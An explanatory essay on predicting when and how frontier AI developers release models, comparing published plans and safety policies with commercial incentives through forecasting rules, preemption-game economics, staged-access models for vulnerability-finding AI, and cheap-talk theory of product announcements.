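# Predicting when and how frontier AI developers release their models: published plans versus commercial incentives

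## Release decisions, published plans and commercial pressures

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. When a developer finishes a model, it must decide whether to release it and, if so, when, to whom, in what form and with what safeguards. Customers, rivals and governments want to know these release decisions in advance. They can read what developers publish about their intentions in mission statements, roadmaps and safety policies. They can also look at a developer's competitors, investors and computing bills, and try to work out what it will find worth doing, whatever it has published.

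Forecasters disagree about how much money determines release decisions. The scenario *AI 2027* requires at least one leading developer to put most of its resources into AI for its own use. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (April 2025), Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, three forecasters at the company FutureSearch, doubted that many developers would do this, because OpenAI, the most likely candidate, had so far talked more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

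### The parts of a release decision

A forecast that a model will come out in June covers only one part of the release decision, the date. Even the date can be ambiguous, because employees, selected testers and the public may get access at different times. Developers also decide separately whether to release a model to everyone or only to selected organisations or users, which is called a restricted release. Anthropic chose a restricted release for its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

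Forms of release differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps. Claude and ChatGPT are available only through services their owners run, while anyone can download and modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A developer that runs the service can later tighten the limits or withdraw the model, but it can't do either to copies that other people have downloaded.

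Developers release models with safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, these include classifiers that guard against dangerous uses, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Building and testing safeguards takes time, so decisions about them often affect the release date. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged to prospective shareholders that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

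Developers usually deploy a model internally before giving outsiders access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Internal deployment has become more important since then. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

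Internal use is also the hardest part for outsiders to observe. Stix and colleagues suspect that safeguards inside a company may be weaker than those on the public product, because concerns about reputation and customers' demands give a developer less reason to invest in internal safeguards. They call this speculative because there is little public information. Outsiders may therefore have to wait months to learn whether a forecast about internal deployment was right.

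Assessing the timing of a release separately from its safeguards is useful because published plans could predict one well and commercial incentives the other. A single verdict on "the release" would hide that difference. Safety policies cover safeguards at length but contain very little about dates. Revenue gives a developer a reason to launch in one quarter rather than the next, but it is a poor guide to whether the launch will include a screen for questions about biological weapons.

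### Three kinds of stated plan

A stated plan is any public statement by a developer of what it intends to do. The broadest kind is the mission statement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose is compatible with almost any release decision, since a developer could cite it to hold a model back out of caution or to release it sooner for its benefits. Mission statements also change. OpenAI rewrote its own six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

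A dated roadmap names a product or capability and says when to expect it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Stix and colleagues collect both remarks, and neither is a firm promise to release anything. Altman wrote only that agents "may" arrive, so his statement would not have been wrong if none had. Amodei gave a date for a capability, which a company can have for a long time before selling it. A roadmap is useful to a forecaster only if it names something whose arrival outsiders can observe.

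A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way if a stated condition is met. Anthropic made such commitments in its first scaling policy, in September 2023. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, for instance in helping to create dangerous weapons, stricter safeguards had to be in place, whatever Anthropic's competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite, separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of others from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to following alone.

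In the July 2026 version, 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that are associated with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end this delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

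Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where the commercial reasons to release are strongest. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It reasons that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could end up setting the pace. That may be correct, but it leaves forecasters without a firm prediction from the policy in the situation where one would be most useful.

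Stated plans also differ in how binding they are. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, urges developers to explain their plans for various situations but to distinguish these explanations from binding commitments. Anthropic makes this distinction for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, though it will publicly grade its progress towards them. Economists would separate cheap talk from costly signals by what a company would lose if it broke its word.

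### What a release is worth to a developer

A commercial incentive is a gain or loss in revenue, market share, funding or share price that depends on the release decision. Anthropic's listing in the autumn of 2026 made many of the relevant figures public, so most of what follows is about that company.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. This figure overstates how much revenue a launch adds, since many customers switch from an older model they would have kept paying for. Still, Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude had increased sales. It also warned that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

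Holding back a finished model is expensive because its value falls over time. According to figures from the investment research firm Morningstar, cited by TechCentral.ie, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, or about 15% a month if the decline was steady. On that trend, a developer that delayed a release by two months would find the price for its model's level of performance more than a quarter lower.

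Customers can also switch to other models. On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different AI models, open models' share of the text handled rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still kept nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so a company can lose volume much faster than it loses money. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, when revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, but also mentions customers' trouble with its data-retention rules and a possible seasonal dip. One quarter of data is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

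Investors can also influence when models are released. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's product releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. Shareholders who follow that advice give management a reason to avoid visible delays. Anthropic's legal duties partly counter this pressure, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI once treated pressure from investors as a danger in itself, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the company capped shareholders' returns to avoid an incentive to chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic.

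Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, and the company has to book much of its capacity years before it knows what customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. By the end of September, its committed spending had reached about $895 billion. Income depends on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the risks to the company's liquidity. Having already paid for chips, the company has a reason to offer products that run on them.

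Scarce chips can also give a developer a reason to sell less access to its models. The same hardware can serve customers, train the next model or run AI systems that do research inside the company, and Stix and colleagues argue that this internal research may come to be worth far more than selling access. They add that a developer in a winner-takes-all race may not want competitors to get its best model on the open market. thezvi reads Anthropic's business plan as already centred on using models to build better models. Commercial incentives therefore mostly favour early release over two or three quarters, but over several years they could favour keeping the best model in-house.

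### Two forecasting rules

Both hypotheses can be tested if they are written as forecasting rules. Under the plan rule, the forecaster finds the developer's latest public statement on the part of the decision in question and predicts that the developer will act on it. If no statement applies, the rule gives no forecast. Under the incentive rule, the forecaster lists the developer's options, estimates how each would affect revenue, market share, funding and share price over the next few quarters, and predicts that the developer will choose the most profitable one. The forecaster has to set the time horizon in advance. Otherwise, they could explain any outcome, attributing a launch to next quarter's sales and a withheld model to long-run profit.

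The plan rule and the incentive rule very often make the same forecast. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that reaffirmed "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive levels of capability so that society can come to terms with each (quoted in Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*). The plan rule therefore forecasts frequent releases from OpenAI, and so does the incentive rule, because prices are falling and rivals are close behind. OpenAI's next launch will confirm both forecasts, so it will give no reason to prefer either rule.

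The two rules lead to different predictions about an older OpenAI promise. In its 2018 Charter, the company said it would stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI systems generally smarter than humans) before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A forecaster using the plan rule would expect OpenAI to stop launching rival products once a competitor got that close, while one using the incentive rule would expect it to continue because stopping would mean losing customers to other companies.

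By 2025 the condition for OpenAI's promise to stop competing had arguably been met. Stix and colleagues noted that its two-year trigger matched the timelines some chief executives were giving for AGI. OpenAI kept competing, and the principles it published in April 2026 no longer contain the promise (Euronews, 2026). Predicting from commercial incentives would have been more accurate than relying on the promise. But nobody outside OpenAI could establish that a particular rival was value-aligned or had an even chance of success, so it is hard to show that the company ever broke its word. The episode is stronger evidence against relying on vague conditions than against relying on published plans in general.

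By contrast, one decision by Anthropic seems to fit its published policies better than its commercial incentives. It delayed pre-training a new base model, the first stage of building one, for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Its published policies would lead one to expect stronger security, and losing a month is costly for a company that earns four-fifths of its revenue from recent models. But the delay affected training, and whether it changed any release date is unknown. A stolen model would also have hurt Anthropic commercially, so a forecaster working only from incentives might have predicted the same delay.

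### Slippage and the Brier score

The natural measure for dates is slippage, the actual release date minus the announced date. If a developer announces a model for 30 June and releases it on 21 July, slippage is 21 days. If it releases the model on 25 June, slippage is minus 5 days. The result depends on which release is counted. If selected organisations get the model on 20 June and the public gets it on 10 August, slippage is minus 10 days for the restricted release and 41 days for the general one, and the developer could truthfully claim to have been early. Slippage can't be calculated for a model that is never released, so an average over released models leaves out the worst failures.

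Slippage applies only to announced dates, but much of a release decision consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the weights will be downloadable or whether the public will get access this year. For these, forecasters state a probability and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% that a model will be out by 30 June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is out by then and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a convenient baseline.

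Squaring the error rewards forecasters who state their uncertainty accurately. When an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. With a true chance of 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while rounding up to certainty gives 0.20. This matters for both rules because neither, as stated, attaches a probability to the act it names. A forecaster who treats every announced date as certain will do badly even if developers usually meet their dates. If a developer had met six of its last ten dates, a sensible version of the plan rule would put 60% on the next one, scoring 0.16 if the developer meets it and 0.36 if it does not.

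## Economic models of when a developer releases

Applying the incentive rule requires a way to turn commercial pressure into a release date. Economists model this kind of timing decision as a preemption game, in which each firm gains by waiting but also by moving before its rivals. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) sets out a version for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies researchers who make a breakthrough in private and must decide how long to develop it before publishing. One of its examples is a software company that could launch an application at once or hold it back to remove bugs. A frontier developer with a nearly finished model faces much the same choice.

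### When waiting stops paying

Suppose a developer could release a model today. If it waits a day, its engineers can fix faults or make the model cheaper to run, which would raise the model's value by *g* after subtracting the sales lost by waiting. There is a chance *h* that a rival releases a comparable model during that day. If so, the developer loses *L*, the difference between what its model would have earned as the first of its kind and what it will earn as the second.

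A developer that waits loses *L* if it is beaten, which has probability *h*, and gains *g* otherwise. Its expected gain from waiting is (1 − *h*)*g* − *hL*, or approximately *g* − *hL* when *h* is small. The developer should therefore wait while *g* is larger than *hL* and release once *g* is smaller, so the break-even chance of being beaten is about *g*/*L*.

If a developer gains $2 million for each day it waits and loses $200 million if a rival releases first, it breaks even when the chance of being beaten is 1% a day, or about 26% over a month. If the developer thinks the daily chance is 2%, waiting another day has an expected cost of $4 million, which is more than the $2 million gain, so it releases. If it thinks the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is $1 million, so it waits.

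The rule produces a date because the gain from further work usually shrinks. Suppose the gain starts at $4 million a day and halves every 30 days, while the potential loss from being beaten stays at $200 million. A developer facing a 0.5% daily chance of being beaten releases on day 60. At 1% it releases on day 30, and at 2% it releases immediately. For the same AI model, each doubling of the daily chance brings the release forward by 30 days.

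Bobtcheff and colleagues derive the rule for the case where the loser gets nothing. *L* is then the full value of the work, and the researcher should publish when the percentage growth rate of that value is below the rate at which the rival publishes. Researchers have less reason to hurry when they lose less by coming second. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if firms gain little from preemption, they can all settle on a late date.

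When a developer releases also depends on what it knows about its rivals. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, two researchers who knew they had made the same breakthrough at the same moment would each try to publish just before the other, and neither would spend any time on development. Researchers who can't tell whether they have an active rival still have a reason to wait. More frequent breakthroughs shorten development in this model by raising the risk of being beaten, but better tools for improving a breakthrough make waiting more worthwhile. Rapid progress in AI therefore doesn't by itself imply shorter testing.

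Unlike other development work, testing mainly produces information about whether to release at all. In the model of *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), players who fear that a rival will act first gather less information before taking a risky action, provided they were fairly optimistic initially. By analogy, a developer already confident that its model is safe would be the most likely to cut testing short.

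Some evidence of this trade-off comes from outside frontier AI. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein of structural biology, where promising projects attracted more competitors and teams finished them faster and at lower quality. The paper also examines 66,935 adapted versions of open models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Each additional month between the original model and the adapted one was associated with about 3% fewer likes. But later versions had less time to collect likes before the count in February 2026, and likes are a poor measure of quality.

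### A preliminary model of AI releases

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the preemption game to frontier developers. Qi labels the preprint "Preliminary and incomplete", and some of its conclusions don't follow from its equations.

In one economic model, two firms start work at the same time, and each chooses a release date. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets more than half the market, and both firms value early income more than late income. Releasing an AI model also harms society, though the harm is smaller when quality is higher, and the firms don't pay for it.

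In Qi's worked example, quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), where 1 is a perfect model and time is in arbitrary units. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and future income loses value at a rate of 10% per unit of time. A firm with no rival would release at *t* = 2.40, when quality has reached 91% of the maximum and is improving too slowly to justify further delay.

With two firms, the second to release has no one left to race, so it also waits until time 2.40 and takes the remaining 30% of the market, which is worth 0.21 when discounted to the start. Releasing first is worth less than that while the model is very crude, and becomes equally valuable at time 0.38, when quality is only about 32%. After that, each firm would rather release first than second, so neither can keep to a plan to wait longer, because the other would release just before it.

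The best date for society is 2.64. Firms release before then because they ignore the harm to others and because they race. In this example, racing accounts for almost the entire loss. Qi's measure of social welfare is 0.705 at the best date and 0.702 at the date a firm without rivals would choose, but −0.587 if both firms release at 0.38. This result depends heavily on the assumption that better models are safer. For a model that can find software vulnerabilities, more development may increase the harm it can do.

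Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38. But firms that release together would split the market and earn 0.15 each, while either could earn 0.21 by letting the other go first. One early and one late release fits the equations better and, by Qi's own welfare formula, would roughly halve the loss to society. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) likewise found, in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, that two firms never move at the same time in a closely related game.

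The preprint compares four remedies. A minimum quality standard can move release to 2.64, because firms can no longer launch a cruder model. A tax equal to the harm moves it only to 0.78, because the firms still race. Voluntary commitments can move it to 2.40 if firms can see and punish violations, but have no effect if nothing enforces them.

The fourth remedy is a compulsory waiting period, in which a firm announces that its model is finished, stops work on it and waits for permission to release. Under the equations, the public would get the same model later. The wait postpones income equally for the firm that goes first and the firm that goes second, so the point at which the two positions are equally valuable stays at 0.38, and firms would announce when they would otherwise have released. The equations therefore don't support the result Qi calls the most striking, that firms would announce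 earlier and the public would get a worse model on the same date.

### If a disaster would hit every developer

In Qi's model, harm falls only on society. Developers would have a selfish reason to slow down if a disaster also ended their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

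The firms keep racing if the risk is low and can hold to a safe pace if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, because each firm will slow down if the other does, but not alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. The intermediate case is a problem for the incentive rule, because the same profits and risks are consistent with opposite forecasts.

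Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If rivals see a capability only when a firm deploys it, a longer period of internal use lets the firm build a larger lead before they can respond. At intermediate risk, a long enough delay before deployment makes joint restraint impossible. Bobtcheff and colleagues, however, found that secrecy slows a race, because researchers don't know whether anyone is competing with them. Frontier developers know who their rivals are but don't know their rivals' latest models, so secrecy could either speed up or slow down their race.

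Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The model assumes that three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took this figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and adjusted the strength of competition until the simulated developers chose that speed. Under a common limit on research, the same progress would take 69 months. Because the model covers the speed of development and gives developers no income from customers, it provides little evidence about when they would release a finished AI system.

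### The Oracle's Gambit

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask who should first get a model that finds software vulnerabilities, since it helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The developer can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or release it only to defenders at first and to the public after a chosen number of weeks.

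This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer moves first, then a defender and an attacker compete over one or more vulnerabilities in weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the defender's patch. Each step has a weekly probability of success that depends on the player's AI model. Landolt and colleagues solve the contest for every possible window and choose the one with the highest payoff to the developer, defined as the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

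The model's inputs come from a mix of data, judgement and assumption. The nine-week figure is based on industry data on how long companies take to fix vulnerabilities. To estimate the success probabilities, Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts and draw on benchmark results and developers' documentation. The simulated experts gave Claude Mythos Preview a 26% chance per week of writing a working exploit, up from 14% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%.

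These estimates show why a head start helps the defender. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find one flaw and write an exploit, while a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 12 weeks, and the patch usually comes first. But when both sides used the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as that model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and the defender's welfare barely changed.

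The cost of delay is the weakest part of the calibration. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one that made a window of intermediate length best in a trial run. At that value, a week's delay costs the developer one-twentieth of the damage from one week of attacks on completely unpatched systems. The developer in this model also counts all the defender's losses as its own, which a company that cared only about profit would not do.

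To test how much the uncertain estimates matter, they drew 150 sets of success probabilities for each step from one model to the next and solved the game again with a single vulnerability.

| Previous model → new model | Draws in which early access for defenders was best | Median window in weeks (10th to 90th percentile) | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 87% | 25 (8–36) | 41% |
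| o4-mini → Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 (9–25) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 (2–15) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 (9–15) | 23% |

With two vulnerabilities, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, giving selected partners early access through Project Glasswing. This form of access matches the economic model's solution. Mozilla reportedly used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release. Landolt and colleagues don't present the 24 weeks as a precise duration, because the conversion from rounds to calendar time is approximate.

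### Does a match with one decision count as a prediction?

Landolt and colleagues built their model after Anthropic had made its decision, and calibrated the model with evidence about Mythos Preview. They describe the result as an interpretation of programmes like Glasswing. To test it as a prediction, someone would have to set the inputs, including the cost of delay, before a developer announced its choice.

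The other rows of the table are a better check, and they count against the model as a forecasting tool. Early access for defenders was the model's best choice at all four steps, but OpenAI and Anthropic released o4-mini, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to the public without a comparable window. The model even favoured a longer window for o4-mini than for Mythos Preview. Using the table's percentages as probabilities of a defenders-first release would have given an average Brier score of about 0.53, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. These misses suggest that developers weigh delay and outside harm differently from the developer in the model, not that the policy is bad advice.

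Landolt and colleagues also leave rival developers out of their model, deferring them to future work. If a competitor released a similar AI model during the early-access window, attackers could use it instead. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) states that early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need 10 weeks on average, the window lasts 24 weeks, and attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute, close to Commey's baseline. If defenders and attackers each have a constant weekly chance of succeeding, defenders have about an 80% chance of finishing in time. If rival releases cut the attackers' average to three months, that chance falls to 56%.

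Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The share of cases in which each is best depends strongly on the range of assumptions tested. A forecaster could therefore find assumptions after the fact to justify almost any release decision.

### From the models to observable behaviour

All these economic models leave out common reasons for delay. A developer may have a finished model but too few chips to serve it, and outsiders could mistake the resulting restricted release for caution. A failed training run or safety test can also delay a launch, however close the competition is, but the stopping rule assumes that work improves a product predictably. Qi sketches a version with random setbacks but doesn't work out its release dates.

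Governments can also change a release date by requiring tests or asking a company to wait. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster as before. But if an audit had to finish before a launch, it could delay the launch by weeks.

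The models treat each developer as a single decision-maker, though its staff may disagree about the value of another week's testing. Qi cites industry sources who described companies overruling employees' requests for delay. Companies also differ in their finances. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) most often explained public deployment by companies' dependence on investors and revenue. Some thought that laboratories inside large technology companies could more easily keep a capability internal. Two developers facing the same rival may therefore lose very different amounts by coming second.

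Outsiders can't observe *g*, *h* or *L* directly, but they can look for events that change one of them. Credible news that a rival is about to launch raises *h*, so a developer following the stopping rule should release earlier and may shorten testing. A model far ahead of the competition lowers *h*, and Qi expects its developer to wait longer. Qi also expects earlier releases as more companies reach the frontier, though each new entrant has a smaller effect than the last.

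With only two firms, the one that loses the race to launch first should then take its time. With three or more, the remaining firms still race for second place. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that this race can become so intense that the second firm moves very early. The first firm would then gain little extra profit by moving even earlier, so the two move together. Qi cites four frontier launches between 12 and 24 November 2025 as evidence of racing. The model with three or more firms can explain such a cluster, but so could a shared cause, such as new chips reaching several developers at once.

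The stopping rule explains less well why a developer would keep its release date when a rival's launch becomes more likely. The developer may be short of chips, still fixing the model, or keeping to a plan it announced earlier.

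## When an announced plan carries information

A developer that has announced a June launch may keep to June even when a rival looks ready to launch first, but only if breaking its word would harm it. Many announcements can be made or broken without any direct penalty, and economists call them cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still be informative, because a listener who believes a lie may act in a way that hurts the liar too.

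### Why customers believe some dates and not others

Suppose a developer knows whether its next model will be ready in three months or twelve, while a customer considers the two equally likely. The customer can wait or sign with a rival today. Compared with signing, waiting is worth 1 to the customer if the model arrives in three months and −3 if it takes twelve. The average is −1, so without further information the customer signs with the rival.

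The developer now says that the model is three months away. If making customers wait a year would turn them against the company and leave it worse off, the developer has no reason to lie, and the customer can believe the announcement. But suppose the developer gains 2 from every customer who waits, however long the wait. It would then say "three months" whether the model was three months or a year away, so the customer learns nothing and signs with the rival. A developer whose model really is three months away therefore loses the sale despite telling the truth. Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a job applicant who describes her ability to an employer.

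More often, a developer wants customers to be a little too optimistic about its dates, but not so optimistic that they feel cheated. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of partial conflict. In its model, the speaker can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and greater conflict allows fewer ranges.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course, includes a version that can be solved by hand. To apply it to release dates, suppose a model will be ready at some point in the next twelve months and customers consider every date equally likely. The developer knows the date and wants customers to expect a date one month earlier. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the date customers expect and the date that side wants them to expect.

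This developer can credibly say whether the model will be ready within eight months or later. It can't credibly name an exact date, because if customers took exact dates literally, it would always name one a month too early. Customers who hear "within eight months" expect the model after four months on average, and those who hear "later" expect it after ten. A developer whose model is nine months away wants customers to expect it in eight. Ten is closer to eight than four is, so the developer truthfully says "later".

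| How much earlier the developer wants customers to expect the model | Most precise statements customers can believe |
|---|---|
| Half a month | "Within 6 months", "6 to 10 months" or "10 to 12 months" |
| One month | "Within 8 months" or "8 to 12 months" |
| Two months | "Within 10 months" or "10 to 12 months" |
| Three months or more | None |

On this logic, even a sincere developer may be unable to credibly convey anything more precise than "later this year", and a forecaster should read an exact date as a range if the developer loses nothing by missing it. These ranges are also narrower for late dates than for early ones. If a company wants to sound early, its announcement of a long wait is therefore more informative than its promise of a quick launch.

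Listeners could also ignore cheap talk altogether, and Farrell and Rabin note that this is always consistent with rational behaviour. They don't think people who share a language behave that way. People usually start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Announcing products that aren't ready

Software companies have missed announced dates so often that the industry has a word, vaporware, for products that appear long after their announcement or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 important software products that were introduced between 1985 and 1995 and had been announced beforehand. Of these, 47% came out more than three months late.

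That figure alone doesn't show how many companies were bluffing. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, only 16% finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature. Companies cancelled more than 30%. With results like these, many sincere announcements would have turned out wrong.

Some companies still have a reason to mislead. A rival that expects to face a strong product may decide not to develop its own, and *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses how an established firm might use false announcements to deter rivals in this way. Customers may also postpone buying from competitors, but the company's own customers may postpone too. *Vaporware* (2008) weighs these two effects and concludes that bluffing is profitable only if the company has a small enough market share, and so few sales of its own to lose, and the promised product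 is much better than the existing one.

The risk of losing current sales probably restrains AI developers less than it restrained sellers of boxed software, because a subscriber who expects a better model next month can keep paying and switch when it arrives. The 47% figure is harder to apply to AI developers, because they can release an unfinished model as a preview and say that they met their date.

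The main check on bluffing is reputation. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in another paper titled *Vaporware*, show that product announcements can convey some information even when a false announcement carries no direct penalty, because a company wants customers to believe it next time. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, cite conditions under which a manager will almost always tell the truth. The manager must be patient, listeners must judge the record over a long period, and later results must show well enough whether the manager was truthful. A frontier developer that expects one company to win the AI race within two years may not be patient in this sense, since it would have little use for a good reputation afterwards.

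### Making a statement expensive to break

A costly signal is a statement or act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it. Suppose the developer in the first example, which gains 2 from every customer who waits, offers to pay each of them 3 if the model isn't ready in three months. A developer that needs twelve months would gain 2 and pay 3, so it would not make the offer. Real developers are unsure of their own dates, but whether the offer is worthwhile still depends on how likely they are to be on time. A developer with a 90% chance of being on time expects to gain 1.7 per customer, and one with a 10% chance expects to lose 0.7.

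In a brief on AI policy, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls commitments of this kind "tying hands". The speaker loses something only if it backs down. CSET distinguishes them from sunk costs, which the speaker incurs up front. A developer that has rented extra computing for the summer has incurred a sunk cost, but the chips can also run an old model, so the rental is weak evidence that a new one will launch in June.

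The clearest way for an AI developer to commit to a release date is to sign contracts that let customers leave or claim money if the model is late. Even without a penalty clause, a delay can lose the developer business. A bank that has scheduled the replacement of an old system around a promised model, for example, may switch to another supplier. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed product deadlines and found that announcing the delay reduced their market value by an average of 5.25%.

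Employees can make it harder for a company to break its promises about safeguards, since some will have joined because of those promises and may resign if management doesn't keep them. They can see whether the company is doing the promised work long before outsiders can. How much the threat of resignations restrains management depends on how hard the employees are to replace and how much money they would forfeit by leaving.

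Some statements carry more legal risk than others. Rogers and Stocken explain that a 1995 US statute protects forward-looking statements that managers make in good faith. It doesn't protect a manager who knew that a forecast was false, although opponents called it a "license to lie". It also doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a careless forecast is riskier in a first prospectus than in a later earnings call. Even in a prospectus, the law punishes deception, so it would not punish a company for sincerely planning a June launch and later choosing September.

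Most real announcements fall between claims that carry no penalty if false and facts that listeners can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a continuum. Investors seem able to tell roughly where a product announcement falls. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that investors rewarded announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored bluffs. An AI developer could provide such evidence by giving access to outside testers, who would notice if the model didn't exist or didn't work.

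### Who the roadmap is for

Companies direct product announcements at customers, competitors, distributors and investors, as Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) describe. Recruits and regulators also read AI roadmaps, and each audience gives the developer a reason to say something different.

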